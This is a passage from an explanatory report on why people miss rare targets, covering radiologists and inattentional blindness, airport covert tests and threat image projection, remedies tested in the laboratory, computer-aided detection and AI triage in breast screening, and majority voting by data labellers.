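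It isn't clear whether clinical relevance helped. A smaller share of radiologists missed the tumour (66%) than the gorilla (83%), but the samples were small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 52% to 78% for the tumour and 64% to 93% for the gorilla. The abnormality's position may matter more. The lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, near the lungs, and the breast tumour was outside it. Williams and colleagues suggest that radiologists with a difficult task pay less attention to areas outside the organ they are examining.

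Experience didn't seem to help either. The 26 trainees averaged about four years of experience, and the 24 fully qualified radiologists about 21 years. Those who noticed the tumour averaged 12.8 years of experience, and those who missed it 12.1. Chest specialists did no better than the others, and the radiologists who missed the tumour were about as good at finding nodules as those who noticed it.

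But the study compares radiologists only with one another. The gorilla experiment also included people who had never read a scan, and they did worse than the radiologists. Williams and colleagues suggest that beginners may be at a disadvantage because an unfamiliar task takes up more of their attention. Once someone knows how to read a scan, further years of practice may add little protection. Fifty radiologists are also too few to rule out a modest benefit from further experience. Those who noticed the tumour read an average of 55 chest scans a week, compared with 33 for those who missed it, but the statistical tests were inconclusive about whether this difference was real.

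To check that the abnormalities were easy to see, Williams and colleagues gave the same scan and a normal one to 30 other radiologists. This time, they asked which abnormalities on a list were present, and the list included a breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes. Only one radiologist (3%) missed the breast mass and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. None of them reported either abnormality in the normal scan, so they weren't just ticking everything on the list.

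The fall from 66% to 3% shows that most radiologists can see the tumour when they look for it, but the instruction may not explain the whole difference. The second group did the study online and read only two scans, one of which contained the tumour. For the first group, the tumour was in one of six scans, and they had already marked nodules on several others. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier scans may have influenced the first group, and that their results depend on a single case.

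Satisfaction of search could also have contributed, but finding nodules doesn't seem to be enough to make radiologists miss a tumour when they are also looking for one. The last scan contained 11 lung nodules, and most radiologists would have found several before they got to the breast. The second group saw the same nodules and 29 of the 30 reported them, yet only one missed the tumour. Williams and colleagues add that a subsequent search miss usually involves a known target, often of the same type as the first, whereas their radiologists missed something they hadn't been asked to find.

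Radiologists might do better in a clinic. They are expected to report any important abnormality, whatever the reason for the scan, and some have search routines for this, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. In the experiment, they were told only to mark nodules, so they may have dropped those routines. But a clinic also has more interruptions. There is little other research to settle the question. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five papers that specifically investigated inattentional blindness in radiology.

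### Separating the unexpected from the rare

The low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear. Satisfaction of search depends on what the reader has just found, and inattentional blindness on what the reader was told, or has decided, to look for. A rare target can still be expected. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues knew they were looking for breast cancer but missed many of the planted cases.

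A target can also be unexpected without being rare. Incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, appear in about a quarter of diagnostic images, according to a review that Williams and colleagues cite. They are common as a group, but any one kind is rare, and the doctor's request doesn't mention it. A radiologist might miss a breast tumour on a lung scan because such tumours seldom appear there, because nobody asked about the breast, or for both reasons.

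A better test than comparing Williams's two groups would be to change only the instruction. All the radiologists would read the same scans in the same order, with a breast tumour in the last one. Half would be asked to mark lung nodules, and the other half to mark nodules and any breast mass. The tumour would be equally rare for both groups, so a difference in misses would be due to what they were looking for. If both groups missed it about equally often, rarity would be the better explanation.

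The opposite test, which keeps the instruction fixed and makes the tumours more common, is much harder to run. Once radiologists notice one breast tumour, they start looking for others, so the next one is no longer unexpected and each person can provide only one useful answer. Such an experiment would need about 85 radiologists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 66% to 45%. That is more than three times as many as looked for nodules in the gorilla study.

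## Covert tests and projected threat images at airports

Officials can't count the weapons that passengers carry through a checkpoint unnoticed, so they test screeners with simulated threats. In a covert test, undercover officials try to get a simulated threat past screeners who don't know about the test. Airports also use a quicker and much more frequent check called threat image projection, in which software inserts stored images of weapons or explosives into the X-ray pictures of real bags. This checks only how well one officer reads the X-ray screen, whereas a covert test covers the whole checkpoint.

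### How a covert test works

Testers start from a written scenario, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The scenario specifies the threat item, such as a gun or a simulated bomb, and whether to hide it on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag or in a checked suitcase. The team tells the airport's senior TSA official and the local police that tests are about to begin. A tester posing as a passenger then goes through the document check, the metal detector or body scanner, and the X-ray. Afterwards, the team goes over the result with the officers and their supervisors. By law, an officer who fails must complete remedial training before doing that task again.

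Two TSA offices run covert tests. The Inspection office looks for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the machines and the rules, while the Security Operations office tests only whether officers follow procedures. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, runs independent tests. So does GAO, according to TSA's *Covert Testing*. Before Congress created the TSA in 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the checkpoints, which airlines ran, mostly through security contractors.

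### Results up to 2006

Screeners found most of the weapons in the FAA's early tests. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (1987), they missed 13% in about 700 X-ray tests in 1978, a rate that both the FAA and the airlines found alarming. In 1981 and 1982, they missed 11% at the X-ray machine and 17% at the metal detector. By late 1986, these miss rates were 21% and 18%, and screeners who searched bags by hand failed to identify the weapon in 47 of 249 tests (19%). Detection rates at major airports ranged from 34% to 99%.

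These tests were easy. An inspector could pack only two or three things with the weapon, such as a sweater, a book and a shirt, and wasn't allowed to hide it among other objects. Screeners also knew some of the inspectors by sight, which the FAA acknowledged might explain the high detection rates in some places.

A checkpoint can be unreliable even when each of its steps is fairly reliable. GAO staff watched one test in which the X-ray operator correctly picked out a bag containing a mock pipe bomb, but the colleague who searched the bag didn't recognise the bomb, put it back and let the tester go on to the gate. If X-ray operators flag 79% of weapons and searchers recognise 81% of those, together they stop only 64%. The FAA tested the two steps separately, so the 64% is an illustration, not a measured rate.

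In 1997, the FAA began treating its test results as sensitive security information, so most later figures come from leaks and press reports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000) describes joint tests with an unnamed foreign country, whose screeners found the test objects at more than twice the American rate, so the American rate must have been below 50%. Weapons are presumably rare at checkpoints in both countries, so rarity is unlikely to explain the gap. Staff turnover might explain it, though GAO couldn't establish that it was the cause. Annual turnover averaged 126% at 19 large American airports, compared with about 50% or less in the five countries GAO visited.

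The same review found that the FAA had reported progress when there was none. The FAA tested screeners with standard objects, such as guns, and with simulated bombs, which were harder to spot, then combined the results. In 1999, it ran more of the easy tests and fewer of the hard ones. If screeners find 80% of the standard objects and 40% of the simulated bombs, an equal mix gives a detection rate of 60%, while a mix with three standard objects for every bomb gives 70% without any improvement in screening.

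The Village Voice's *Fear of Flying* reports far worse results for the FAA's Red Team, a small unit that imitated attackers. The team reportedly breached security in 446 of 450 attempts at San Francisco in 1998 and in all 13 attempts at Frankfurt in 1996. No official source confirms these numbers, and some of the attempts may not have involved the passenger checkpoint.

The inspector general's tests in November 2003 also found that screeners were missing some knives, guns and explosives. The reasons involved equipment, training, procedures and management, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Airport Screening Still Fails Tests* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004).

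In 2006, agents posing as passengers carried fake bombs or bomb parts through checkpoints at two of the busiest US airports. Screeners failed 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare (Police Magazine, 2007). With samples this small, the gap between the airports is about as large as chance could easily produce. Screeners at Newark failed 20 of 22 tests the same year, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Airport Screeners Still Aren't Any Good*. Testers there hid fake explosives under bottles of water, beneath clothing and under a leg bandage.

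| Year | Tester and place | Tests | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | FAA, X-ray only | about 700 | 13% |
| 1986 | FAA, hand searches only | 249 | 19% |
| 2006 | TSA, Los Angeles | 70 | 75% |
| 2006 | TSA, Chicago O'Hare | 75 | 60% |
| 2006 | Undercover federal agents, Newark | 22 | 91% |
| 2015 | Inspector general, several airports | 70 | 96% |

### The 2015 and 2017 rounds

The best-known covert tests are those the inspector general ran in 2015. ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that TSA officers failed 67 of 70 tests, citing officials briefed on the results. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. In one test, a tester set off the metal detector, and the officer who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

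With 67 failures in 70 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 88% to 99%, so chance can't account for such a bad result. It is less clear how widely the result applies, because CNN's report mentions dozens of airports, while The Washington Times (2015) says investigators ran the tests at eight. John Roth, then the inspector general, attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error.

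In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*, the agency said the tests had focused on "only a discrete segment" of its capabilities, but Roth (2015) told a House committee that they had examined checkpoint operations as a whole under realistic conditions. These statements can both be true, because aviation security also includes intelligence and watch lists. Roth (2016), in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, says the tests covered the body scanner's Automated Target Recognition Software as well as the screeners.

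The department classified the validated results as Secret, so the public has only the leaked figure and doesn't know how many of the 67 items were on the testers' bodies, how many were in bags, or how many appeared on an X-ray operator's screen.

The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017 but didn't publish a failure rate. The TSA accepted the eight recommendations that followed. According to International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures*, a member of Congress called the classified briefing "disturbing". A Slashdot headline from that year, *Airport Security Fails 17 Times Out of 18 In Minneapolis*, is a weak source, and 18 tests at one airport would be a very small sample.

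In 2014, the inspector general's office also found significant vulnerabilities in checked baggage screening and no improvement since its 2009 report, according to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019). By 2014, the TSA had spent $540 million on equipment for screening checked bags and $11 million on training. The office attributed the vulnerabilities to both people and machines.

### How well the TSA ran its own tests

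In 2019, GAO reviewed the quality of the tests but left out their results, which the department keeps classified. Its main finding was that tests run by an airport's own staff overstated officers' performance.

Security Operations checked those tests by having teams from headquarters run the same scenarios. GAO compared detection rates in about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. In each of three six-month periods, officers at checkpoints found fewer items when the testers came from headquarters, and the gap was larger than the TSA's limit. For checked baggage, the two sets of results agreed closely enough.

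Lapses in secrecy probably explain part of the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. An officer at another airport said colleagues often recognised a test because the testers used the same bag every time. About 80 local teams also built their own threat items, partly from materials they bought themselves, so some items were easier to find than others. The TSA nonetheless reported the local teams' detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

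The Inspection office used much stricter methods after a redesign in 2016. It picked airports at random from the relevant size groups, hid identical items in the same way each time, and gave testers detailed cover stories. Testers tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word of a test spreads quickly. They also had to wait before returning to an airport. They ran one scenario, with assembled explosive devices in carry-on bags, 280 times. A sample of that size can estimate a failure rate near 50% to within about six percentage points, compared with about 12 points for 70 tests.

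Inspection had submitted nine vulnerabilities to the TSA's formal process for addressing them since 2015, but by September 2018 the agency had not formally resolved any. GAO told Congress in 2019 that the TSA had since set time frames for the main steps of the process.

### The classified tests of 2025

In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported on a further round of covert tests by the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari. His investigators had raised serious concerns about screening at airports nationwide. One was that the scanners might not detect threats in footwear well enough to support the department's July 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on.

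The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November 2025. The TSA had 90 days to say whether it agreed with the findings and what it would do, but almost five months later it had not replied. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had testified that all the recommendations were already in place, but Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

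In April 2026, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA end its shoes-on policy. According to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026), the classified report found that the scanners can't screen shoes effectively. As of early October 2026, nobody had published a failure rate for these tests.

### Why the failures can't be blamed on rarity

Covert tests are more realistic than laboratory experiments because the hidden item turns up among ordinary passengers on an ordinary shift. If rarity makes officers miss things, it does so in these tests too. But we can't tell from the results how much rarity contributes, because a test can fail for many other reasons.

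Some failures have nothing to do with what an officer expects. If a scanner can't detect an explosive in a shoe, even an officer who expects to find one will miss it unless he has the shoe taken off. GAO's 2008 review of covert testing lists equipment that doesn't detect the item, officers who don't follow procedures, and weaknesses in the procedures themselves as possible causes. Of these, only officers' failure to follow procedures could be an effect of rarity, and it could equally be an effect of poor training or long queues.

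It is harder to explain why the officer missed the explosive taped to the man's back. The alarm should have made a threat seem more likely, but most passengers who set off a metal detector have forgotten a belt or some coins, so threats are still very rare among the people officers pat down. Rarity could have made the officer careless, or he could have been bad at pat-downs.

The testers also decide how hard a test is. The TSA says its testers devise harder tests once officers begin to find the hidden items consistently. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means the failure rate depends partly on the testers' ingenuity. In the FAA's early tests, the weapon lay in a bag with only two or three other things, while at least one tester in 2015 had a fake explosive taped to his back. The rise in misses from 13% to 96% is therefore not evidence that screeners got worse, let alone that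 threats became rarer.

A covert test also records only hits and misses, not false alarms, so its results can't distinguish officers who are poor at spotting threats from officers who are reluctant to report what they see.

Nobody runs the same covert tests at high prevalence, which would isolate the effect of rarity. San Francisco came closest. Screeners there were tested several times a day and found about 80% of the fake bombs, compared with 25% in Los Angeles and 40% at O'Hare, according to a leaked TSA report that Schneier describes in *New TSA Report*. The report credited constant testing with making screeners "more suspicious as well as more capable of recognizing (bomb) components". In signal detection terms, their criterion fell and their sensitivity rose.

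This fits the low-prevalence effect but is weak evidence for it. Even with several tests a day, prevalence would be very low, for example 0.025% with five tests among 20,000 passengers. It seems more likely that the screeners learned what bomb parts look like and worried about the next test. They may also have learned to recognise the testers, as officers at other airports did. The three airports had different staff and managers, and nobody assigned the frequent tests at random.

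### How threat image projection works

The idea of showing inspectors artificial targets is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to remarks the psychologist Donald Broadbent made in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. By 2000, the FAA was introducing the technique to keep screeners alert and record how well they did.

During normal screening, the X-ray machine's software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb at a random position in the images of a small share of passengers' bags. If the officer at the machine presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the officer looks at the bag again without it. If not, the bag goes for a search or an explosives test. The system also shows the officer any projected image they missed, and it records every response.

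*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed field data, covering 1,199,838 projected images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The target was to project a threat image into 2.9% of cabin bags, within the usual range of 1% to 4%.

This raises the prevalence an officer experiences to 2.9%, or a threat in about one bag in 34, which is nearly 9,000 times the rate of guns in American carry-on items (one in 300,000). If people judge prevalence from roughly their last 48 trials, as Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment suggested, about three in four runs of 48 bags would include at least one threat, instead of almost none.

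Signal detection theory predicts a large benefit from projection. An inspector with a d′ of 2.5 who minimised total errors would miss almost every threat at a prevalence of one in 300,000 and 56% of them at 2.9%. A neutral criterion would reduce misses to 11%. To justify it at 2.9%, the inspector would have to treat a miss as about 33 times as bad as a needless search, compared with 300,000 times at the lower prevalence. Projection also gives officers a personal reason to avoid misses, because European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise them for their results.

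Projection also tells the officer about his misses at once, at least for the artificial threats, which ordinary screening hardly ever does.

Projected images may help officers find some types of threat more than others. In one of the airport's two image libraries, about 65% of the images were bombs, 15% were guns and 15% were knives. If the software showed each image in this library equally often, an officer would see a projected bomb in about 1.9% of bags but a gun in only 0.4%. If officers behave like the players of the phone game, an officer who regularly finds bombs may still miss many of the guns.

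### What hit rates on projected images measure

Screeners find most projected images. Buser and colleagues illustrate their calculations with a hit rate of 80%, and Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found rates for cabin baggage so high that good and poor screeners differed little. These rates aren't comparable with the 4% in the 2015 covert tests, because a projected threat is always in the X-ray image and nobody has tried to disguise it, whereas in a covert test the threat may be under someone's shirt.

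Airports can project enough threat images to avoid a problem that hospitals have with planted cancers, which is that each radiologist sees too few. The screeners at this airport saw an average of about 1,650 images each. Buser and colleagues split each screener's results into two halves and checked how well one predicted the other. About 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners.

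For decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the researchers used, implies that reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. An average screener at this airport would see 390 in just under a year.

A reliable score may not reflect how well a screener detects real threats, so the team also compared the scores with the results of about 1,190 covert tests of 474 of the screeners, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who found more projected images also did better in the covert tests. An earlier comparison by Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another. The European study is the stronger evidence that projected images can be used to distinguish good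 screeners from poor ones, though each screener had only two or three covert tests on average.

That result concerns differences between screeners and doesn't measure how many real threats they miss. If projected images were so easy that everyone scored 20 points too high, the ranking would be the same. Every screener in the study worked with projection, so the data can't show whether it made any of them better at finding real weapons.

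Researchers have also used projected images to look for fatigue. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre where Schwaninger works, describes a field study in which the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then declined faster as the shift went on. The breast-screening records show no significant drop in detection during a session, but airport screeners have passengers waiting and only seconds for each picture. Because the study reports only hits, its results don't show whether tired screeners saw less or became more reluctant to stop a bag.

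### Images that look artificial

The usual objection to projection is that the images can look fake. Software that places a gun in a bag at random may put it across the edge of a laptop, in a position no real gun could take. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at an international airport judged that about a third of a sample of projected images had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario. Years earlier, a supervisor told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that observant screeners could sometimes tell when the system was testing them because of a software glitch.

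If fake-looking images are easier to spot, the overall hit rate overstates how well screeners find threats that look real. For example, if screeners find 95% of the unrealistic third and 75% of the others, their overall hit rate would be about 82%. Screeners could also get into the habit of searching for artefacts, which real weapons don't have. Projection would then raise the prevalence of artefacts and leave real-looking threats rarer than the 2.9% suggests.

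Projection can still be useful despite this objection. Even excluding the unrealistic third of the images, about 1.9% of bags at the European airport would have shown a realistic projected threat, which is thousands of times the rate of guns in American carry-on items. Memorising the images wouldn't have helped screeners much. The two libraries together held about 2,000 images, so the average screener saw each one less than once in four years, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year.

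Some systems for checked baggage get more realistic images by showing a complete stored picture of a bag with a threat inside, between the pictures of real bags. Staff can inspect the stored pictures beforehand and remove any that look wrong or are too easy. These systems can also show stored pictures of bags without threats, so researchers can measure the false alarm rate and separate sensitivity from the criterion.

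The TSA was already projecting threat images at checkpoints across the country before 2015, so the X-ray operators in that year's covert tests had probably been seeing weapons, real or projected, more often than passengers carry them. Officers who pat people down or check the body scanner's alarms get no projected images, so if rarity contributed to the 67 failures, it probably affected those officers more than the X-ray operators.

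An airport could test the effect of rarity directly by changing the projection rate in randomly chosen weeks, for example from 1% to 4%, and comparing the hit rates on the same images. Detecting a rise in the hit rate from 80% to 82% would take roughly 6,000 images at each projection rate, or somewhat more to allow for differences between officers. The European airport projected about 300,000 images a year.

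## Attempts to raise detection of rare targets

Threat image projection is based on the idea that people will miss fewer rare targets if they see targets more often. Psychologists have tested this idea and several other remedies in the laboratory. Many of the other remedies failed, and most of those that worked also led people to report more harmless items as targets.

### Bursts of frequent targets

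In their 2007 follow-up, Wolfe's team had people search simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives, and tested several remedies besides penalties for answering too fast. One was to have two people search the same images. The pair missed about as many targets as the better of the two did alone, because they tended to overlook the same targets. A 2021 study found that a second reader helped, so the value of this remedy is unsettled.

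The team also tried making another object common, so that people would say "yes" more often. People found a rare tool more often when a different tool was common. But putting a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that was in 1%.

Short bursts of frequent targets worked better. According to Weijia Chen and Piers Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people practised on 300 pictures, half of them with a target, and then searched 1,000 at 2% prevalence without feedback. The team inserted ten bursts of 40 pictures among the 1,000. Half of the pictures in these bursts contained a target, and people learned after each answer whether they were right. (Becker and colleagues' paper on probe trials describes a single burst in the middle.) People's miss rate at 2% prevalence was then no higher than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed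 about the same.

The bursts seem to have made people think targets were more common. Caruso and colleagues point out that people got feedback only when targets were frequent, so they probably based their estimate of prevalence on those pictures and kept it for the rest of the search. Ten bursts of 40 add 400 pictures to every 1,000 real ones. Fewer bursts would add less, but the effect of each burst wears off within a few dozen pictures.

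Sensitivity (d′) also rose when Wolfe and colleagues tested a burst on newly trained airport officers, and in the 2011 study of cytologists. Chen and Howe suggest that rarity had lowered d′ in those two tasks but not in the 2007 one, so the bursts could restore the lost sensitivity.

Chen and Howe tested a more extreme version of the remedy. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether the time taken by the second reading would be better spent on planted cases. Volunteers searched noisy pictures for a target present in 4% of them. They worked either in pairs, as in Victoria, or alone with enough planted targets to raise that share to 44%, about 71 planted pictures for every 100 ordinary ones. The researchers told them about the planted targets, since a clinic could hardly deceive its radiologists.

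When the target was a T, the planted targets probably raised both hits and false alarms, and the evidence for a higher d′ was weak, with odds of about three to one. When the target was a blurred disc meant to resemble a tumour, false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and d′ was no higher than with two readers. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. The rise in false alarms was clear, but with only seven pairs of initial readers, they could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

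### Splitting the picture

If people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, giving them less to search at a time might help. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, had people look for a T among Ls and showed them the display in two parts. In one experiment, people saw the left or right half first. In another, the letters from the two parts were mixed across the screen. Neither split reduced the errors. Letting people correct their answers reduced the low-prevalence effect but did not remove it.

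This failure is less surprising because splitting a display in half also halves prevalence. If 2% of displays contain a target, only 1% of half-displays do. Someone searching a half-display has less to look through but even less reason to expect a target.

Showing people which parts of the display they haven't looked at yet doesn't seem to help either. Becker and colleagues review two studies that did this with an eye tracker. The searches were no more thorough, and the low-prevalence effect was no smaller. In another study, filming people while they searched improved their detection in general but didn't change the gap between rare and common targets.

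### Picking the most similar item

In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, Taylor and colleagues (2022) asked participants to pick the item most like the target on every trial, whether or not a target was there. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and participants often picked the target when there was one.

The method works by removing the decision that rarity distorts. People don't have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a "yes", and they can't stop without choosing an item. But at 2% prevalence, 980 of every 1,000 choices would be harmless items, and someone would have to check them. Gillies and Kosovicheva added that check by asking people to pick the item most similar to the target and then say whether it was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect returned in the second answer.

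### Probe trials

Probe trials are extra displays with a known target, scattered through the search. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues found that 50 scattered probes helped about as much as a single burst of 50 trials. Scattered probes would also let an employer see when someone's performance was slipping.

In later experiments, people searched for a T or an O, each at 10% prevalence, while the researchers varied how many of the probes contained each letter. Detection of a letter improved more when more of the probes contained it, and did not improve when none did.

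| Experiment | People | Rare targets found without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With eye tracking | 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| With and without feedback | 81 | 68.7% | 74.4% |

Eye tracking suggested that the probes helped by guiding where people looked. With probes, people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the probes usually contained, and they failed to look at the target in 12.5% of the trials that had one, compared with 17.8% without them. They didn't examine more items before saying "no", and they were no better at recognising a target they had looked at.

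In the last experiment, probes improved detection even without feedback, but only for the letter that appeared in most of them. With feedback, detection of the other letter also improved slightly. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people miss about 30% of probes without it, and a missed probe can't make targets seem more common.

False alarms did not rise, but they were too rare for the researchers to calculate d′. Suppose the false alarm rate started at 1%. If a looser criterion had caused the whole gain in the last experiment, the signal detection model implies that the rate would have risen to about 1.5%. That is less than one extra false alarm per person but about 50 across the 81 people, and no such rise appeared. Better guidance of the eyes is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for simple letters.

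### False feedback and motivation

Telling people they are missing too many targets makes them report targets more often. In 2012, Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed a target on a fifth of the target-free trials. Misses fell and false alarms rose, but people were also earning and losing points, which might have contributed.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes five experiments without such rewards. In the first, 60 people with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, some of them read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. They missed fewer cancers (by 1.63 standard deviations) and raised more false alarms (by 1.29) than people who got no feedback. Their criterion loosened, while d′ did not change detectably. People who read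 that they were doing better than average performed no differently from those without feedback.

People who were told they were doing badly also reported feeling less motivated, so effort alone may not explain the gain. In the second experiment, people also received a false message about false alarms, which was meant to reduce both kinds of error. False alarms still rose, and this time misses did not fall significantly.

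In the other experiments, signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a search for letters but had no detectable effect with mammograms. Reading a passage about the dangers of a missed diagnosis reduced missed cancers by 0.87 standard deviations, with no detectable rise in false alarms. The criterion loosened in this experiment too.

Each condition had only 20 people. Every experiment used 4% prevalence, so the results show that people found more rare targets, but not whether the gap between rare and common targets narrowed. Radiologists may also gain little from being reminded that cancer matters. Another option is to pay people. Navalpakkam and colleagues (2009) reduced the low-prevalence effect with rewards for right answers and penalties for misses.

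### What a looser criterion costs

Most of these remedies lower the criterion, so they increase false alarms as well as hits. For example, an inspector with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1 finds 50% of targets and raises false alarms on 2.3% of other items. If a remedy lowers the criterion to 0.5, the inspector finds 69% of targets and raises false alarms on 6.7% of other items.

Among 1,000 items at 2% prevalence, this shift adds about four hits and 43 false alarms, or about 11 false alarms per extra hit. At 0.3% prevalence, roughly that of North American breast screening, it adds about 77 false alarms per extra hit. The shift is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm at 2% prevalence, or 77 times as bad at 0.3%.

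Evidence for a gain in sensitivity is limited to a few cases. Bursts raised d′ among the airport officers and cytologists, and the pledge raised it in the letter search. Probes probably also raised it for the letters they contained. The two letter results should be treated with caution because, as in the 2005 experiment, people gave almost no false alarms. Chen and Howe's blurred discs, which people easily confused with the background, are a better guide to mammograms, and the apparent gain vanished in the search for them.

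### Marks from a machine

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on an image. Unlike a reminder or a burst of high-prevalence trials, it can provide extra evidence about the particular image. In experiments by Kunar's group, accurate marks reduced the low-prevalence effect, but when the software failed to mark a cancer, people missed more cancers than they did without it.

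In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the software marks 85% of the cancers and 5% of the normal mammograms. The reader has a d′ of 2.5, treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and chooses the best criterion separately for marked and unmarked mammograms.

| | No software | Marked mammograms | Unmarked mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.5% | 7.9% | 0.08% |
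| Best criterion | 0.28 | −0.85 | 1.02 |
| Miss rate | 17% | 2% | 41% |
| False alarm rate | 6.3% | 35% | 1.2% |

The software halves the number of missed cancers, from about eight to four, and cuts false alarms from about 630 to 280. But when it fails to mark a cancer, the reader is more than twice as likely to miss that cancer as they would be without the software. It is reasonable for readers to be less suspicious of an unmarked mammogram, since it is less likely to show cancer.

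The example assumes that the software's failures are unrelated to how hard a cancer is for a person to see. If both tend to miss the same faint tumours, the gain is smaller. Readers may also rely too much on the software, and how much they do so depends partly on what they are told about it and how it presents its marks.

### AI triage in breast screening

Triage software scores each mammogram before anyone reads it, and the score determines how much human attention the mammogram gets. For example, one radiologist might read each low-scoring mammogram and two might read each high-scoring one. This changes the mix of cases each radiologist sees.

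If the software in the invented example sorted the 10,000 women into two groups, the high-scoring group would contain about 540 women, 7.9% of them with cancer. Radiologists reading that group's scans would have good reason to expect cancer. The other group would contain about 9,460 women and only seven or eight cancers, making cancer about six times rarer than in ordinary screening. Any harm from triage would probably fall on those seven or eight women.

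*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research in which using AI as a supporting reader improved breast screening workflow. It also warns that readers might leave more of the work to the software and feel less motivated to search.

A trial comparing triage with ordinary reading could show whether triage as a whole helps, but not how much of the result came from the change in prevalence. For instance, if the high-scoring mammograms also got a second reader, that alone could raise the number of cancers found.

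### Known answers and lifelike targets

Bursts and probes require cases whose right answers are already known, because otherwise nobody can plant targets or give feedback. A hospital can use old mammograms with known outcomes, and data-labeling companies can mix in gold items, which already have verified labels.

The planted targets must also resemble the real ones, though they needn't be identical, since the guns and knives in the 2007 bursts were different examples from those in the rest of the search. But the water bottle did not help people find guns, and T probes did not help them find an O. Real weapons vary far more than letters do, and Becker and colleagues doubt that an airport could show its officers the full range often enough. They think a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might make people look for weapons in general, but nobody has tested this with probes.

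Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection. But according to a guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, projected images may not yet look real enough to make threats seem more common. Even perfectly realistic images could show only the threats that somebody had thought to include, so they might not help officers detect a new kind of bomb.

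## Experiments with people who label data or check AI output

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs of cells sorted into healthy and diseased. Labelling companies often have several workers label each item and keep the majority's answer, assuming that the others will outvote anyone who makes a mistake. Majority voting fails when most of the workers make the same mistake, which can happen when targets are rare.

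### Why a majority can miss more than one person

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) applied majority voting to answers from Trueblood and colleagues' earlier experiments with blood cells. In one of these experiments, 57 students each judged 14 blocks of 80 cells. Half the cells in the first two blocks were blasts. Some students then judged blocks with 10% blasts, and the others judged blocks with 90%.

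At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. Epping and colleagues imitated a labelling company by drawing seven answers at random for each cell and taking the majority answer. At prevalences from 25% to 75%, the majority missed fewer blasts and raised fewer false alarms than the average student. At 10%, it missed more blasts than the average student, and its miss rate rose as the number of voters increased from one to seven.

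Suppose each student recognises a blast with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three recognise it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Subtracting p, the probability that a single student is right, from the sum leaves p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so a majority vote recognises more blasts than a single student if students usually recognise them, and fewer if they usually miss them.

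| Misses by one person | Misses by a majority of three | Misses by a majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |

At 51.1%, the predicted harm is small, and paying six more people brings little benefit. The formula also treats all blasts as equally difficult, but some are obvious and nearly everyone misses others, and extra votes help little with either kind.

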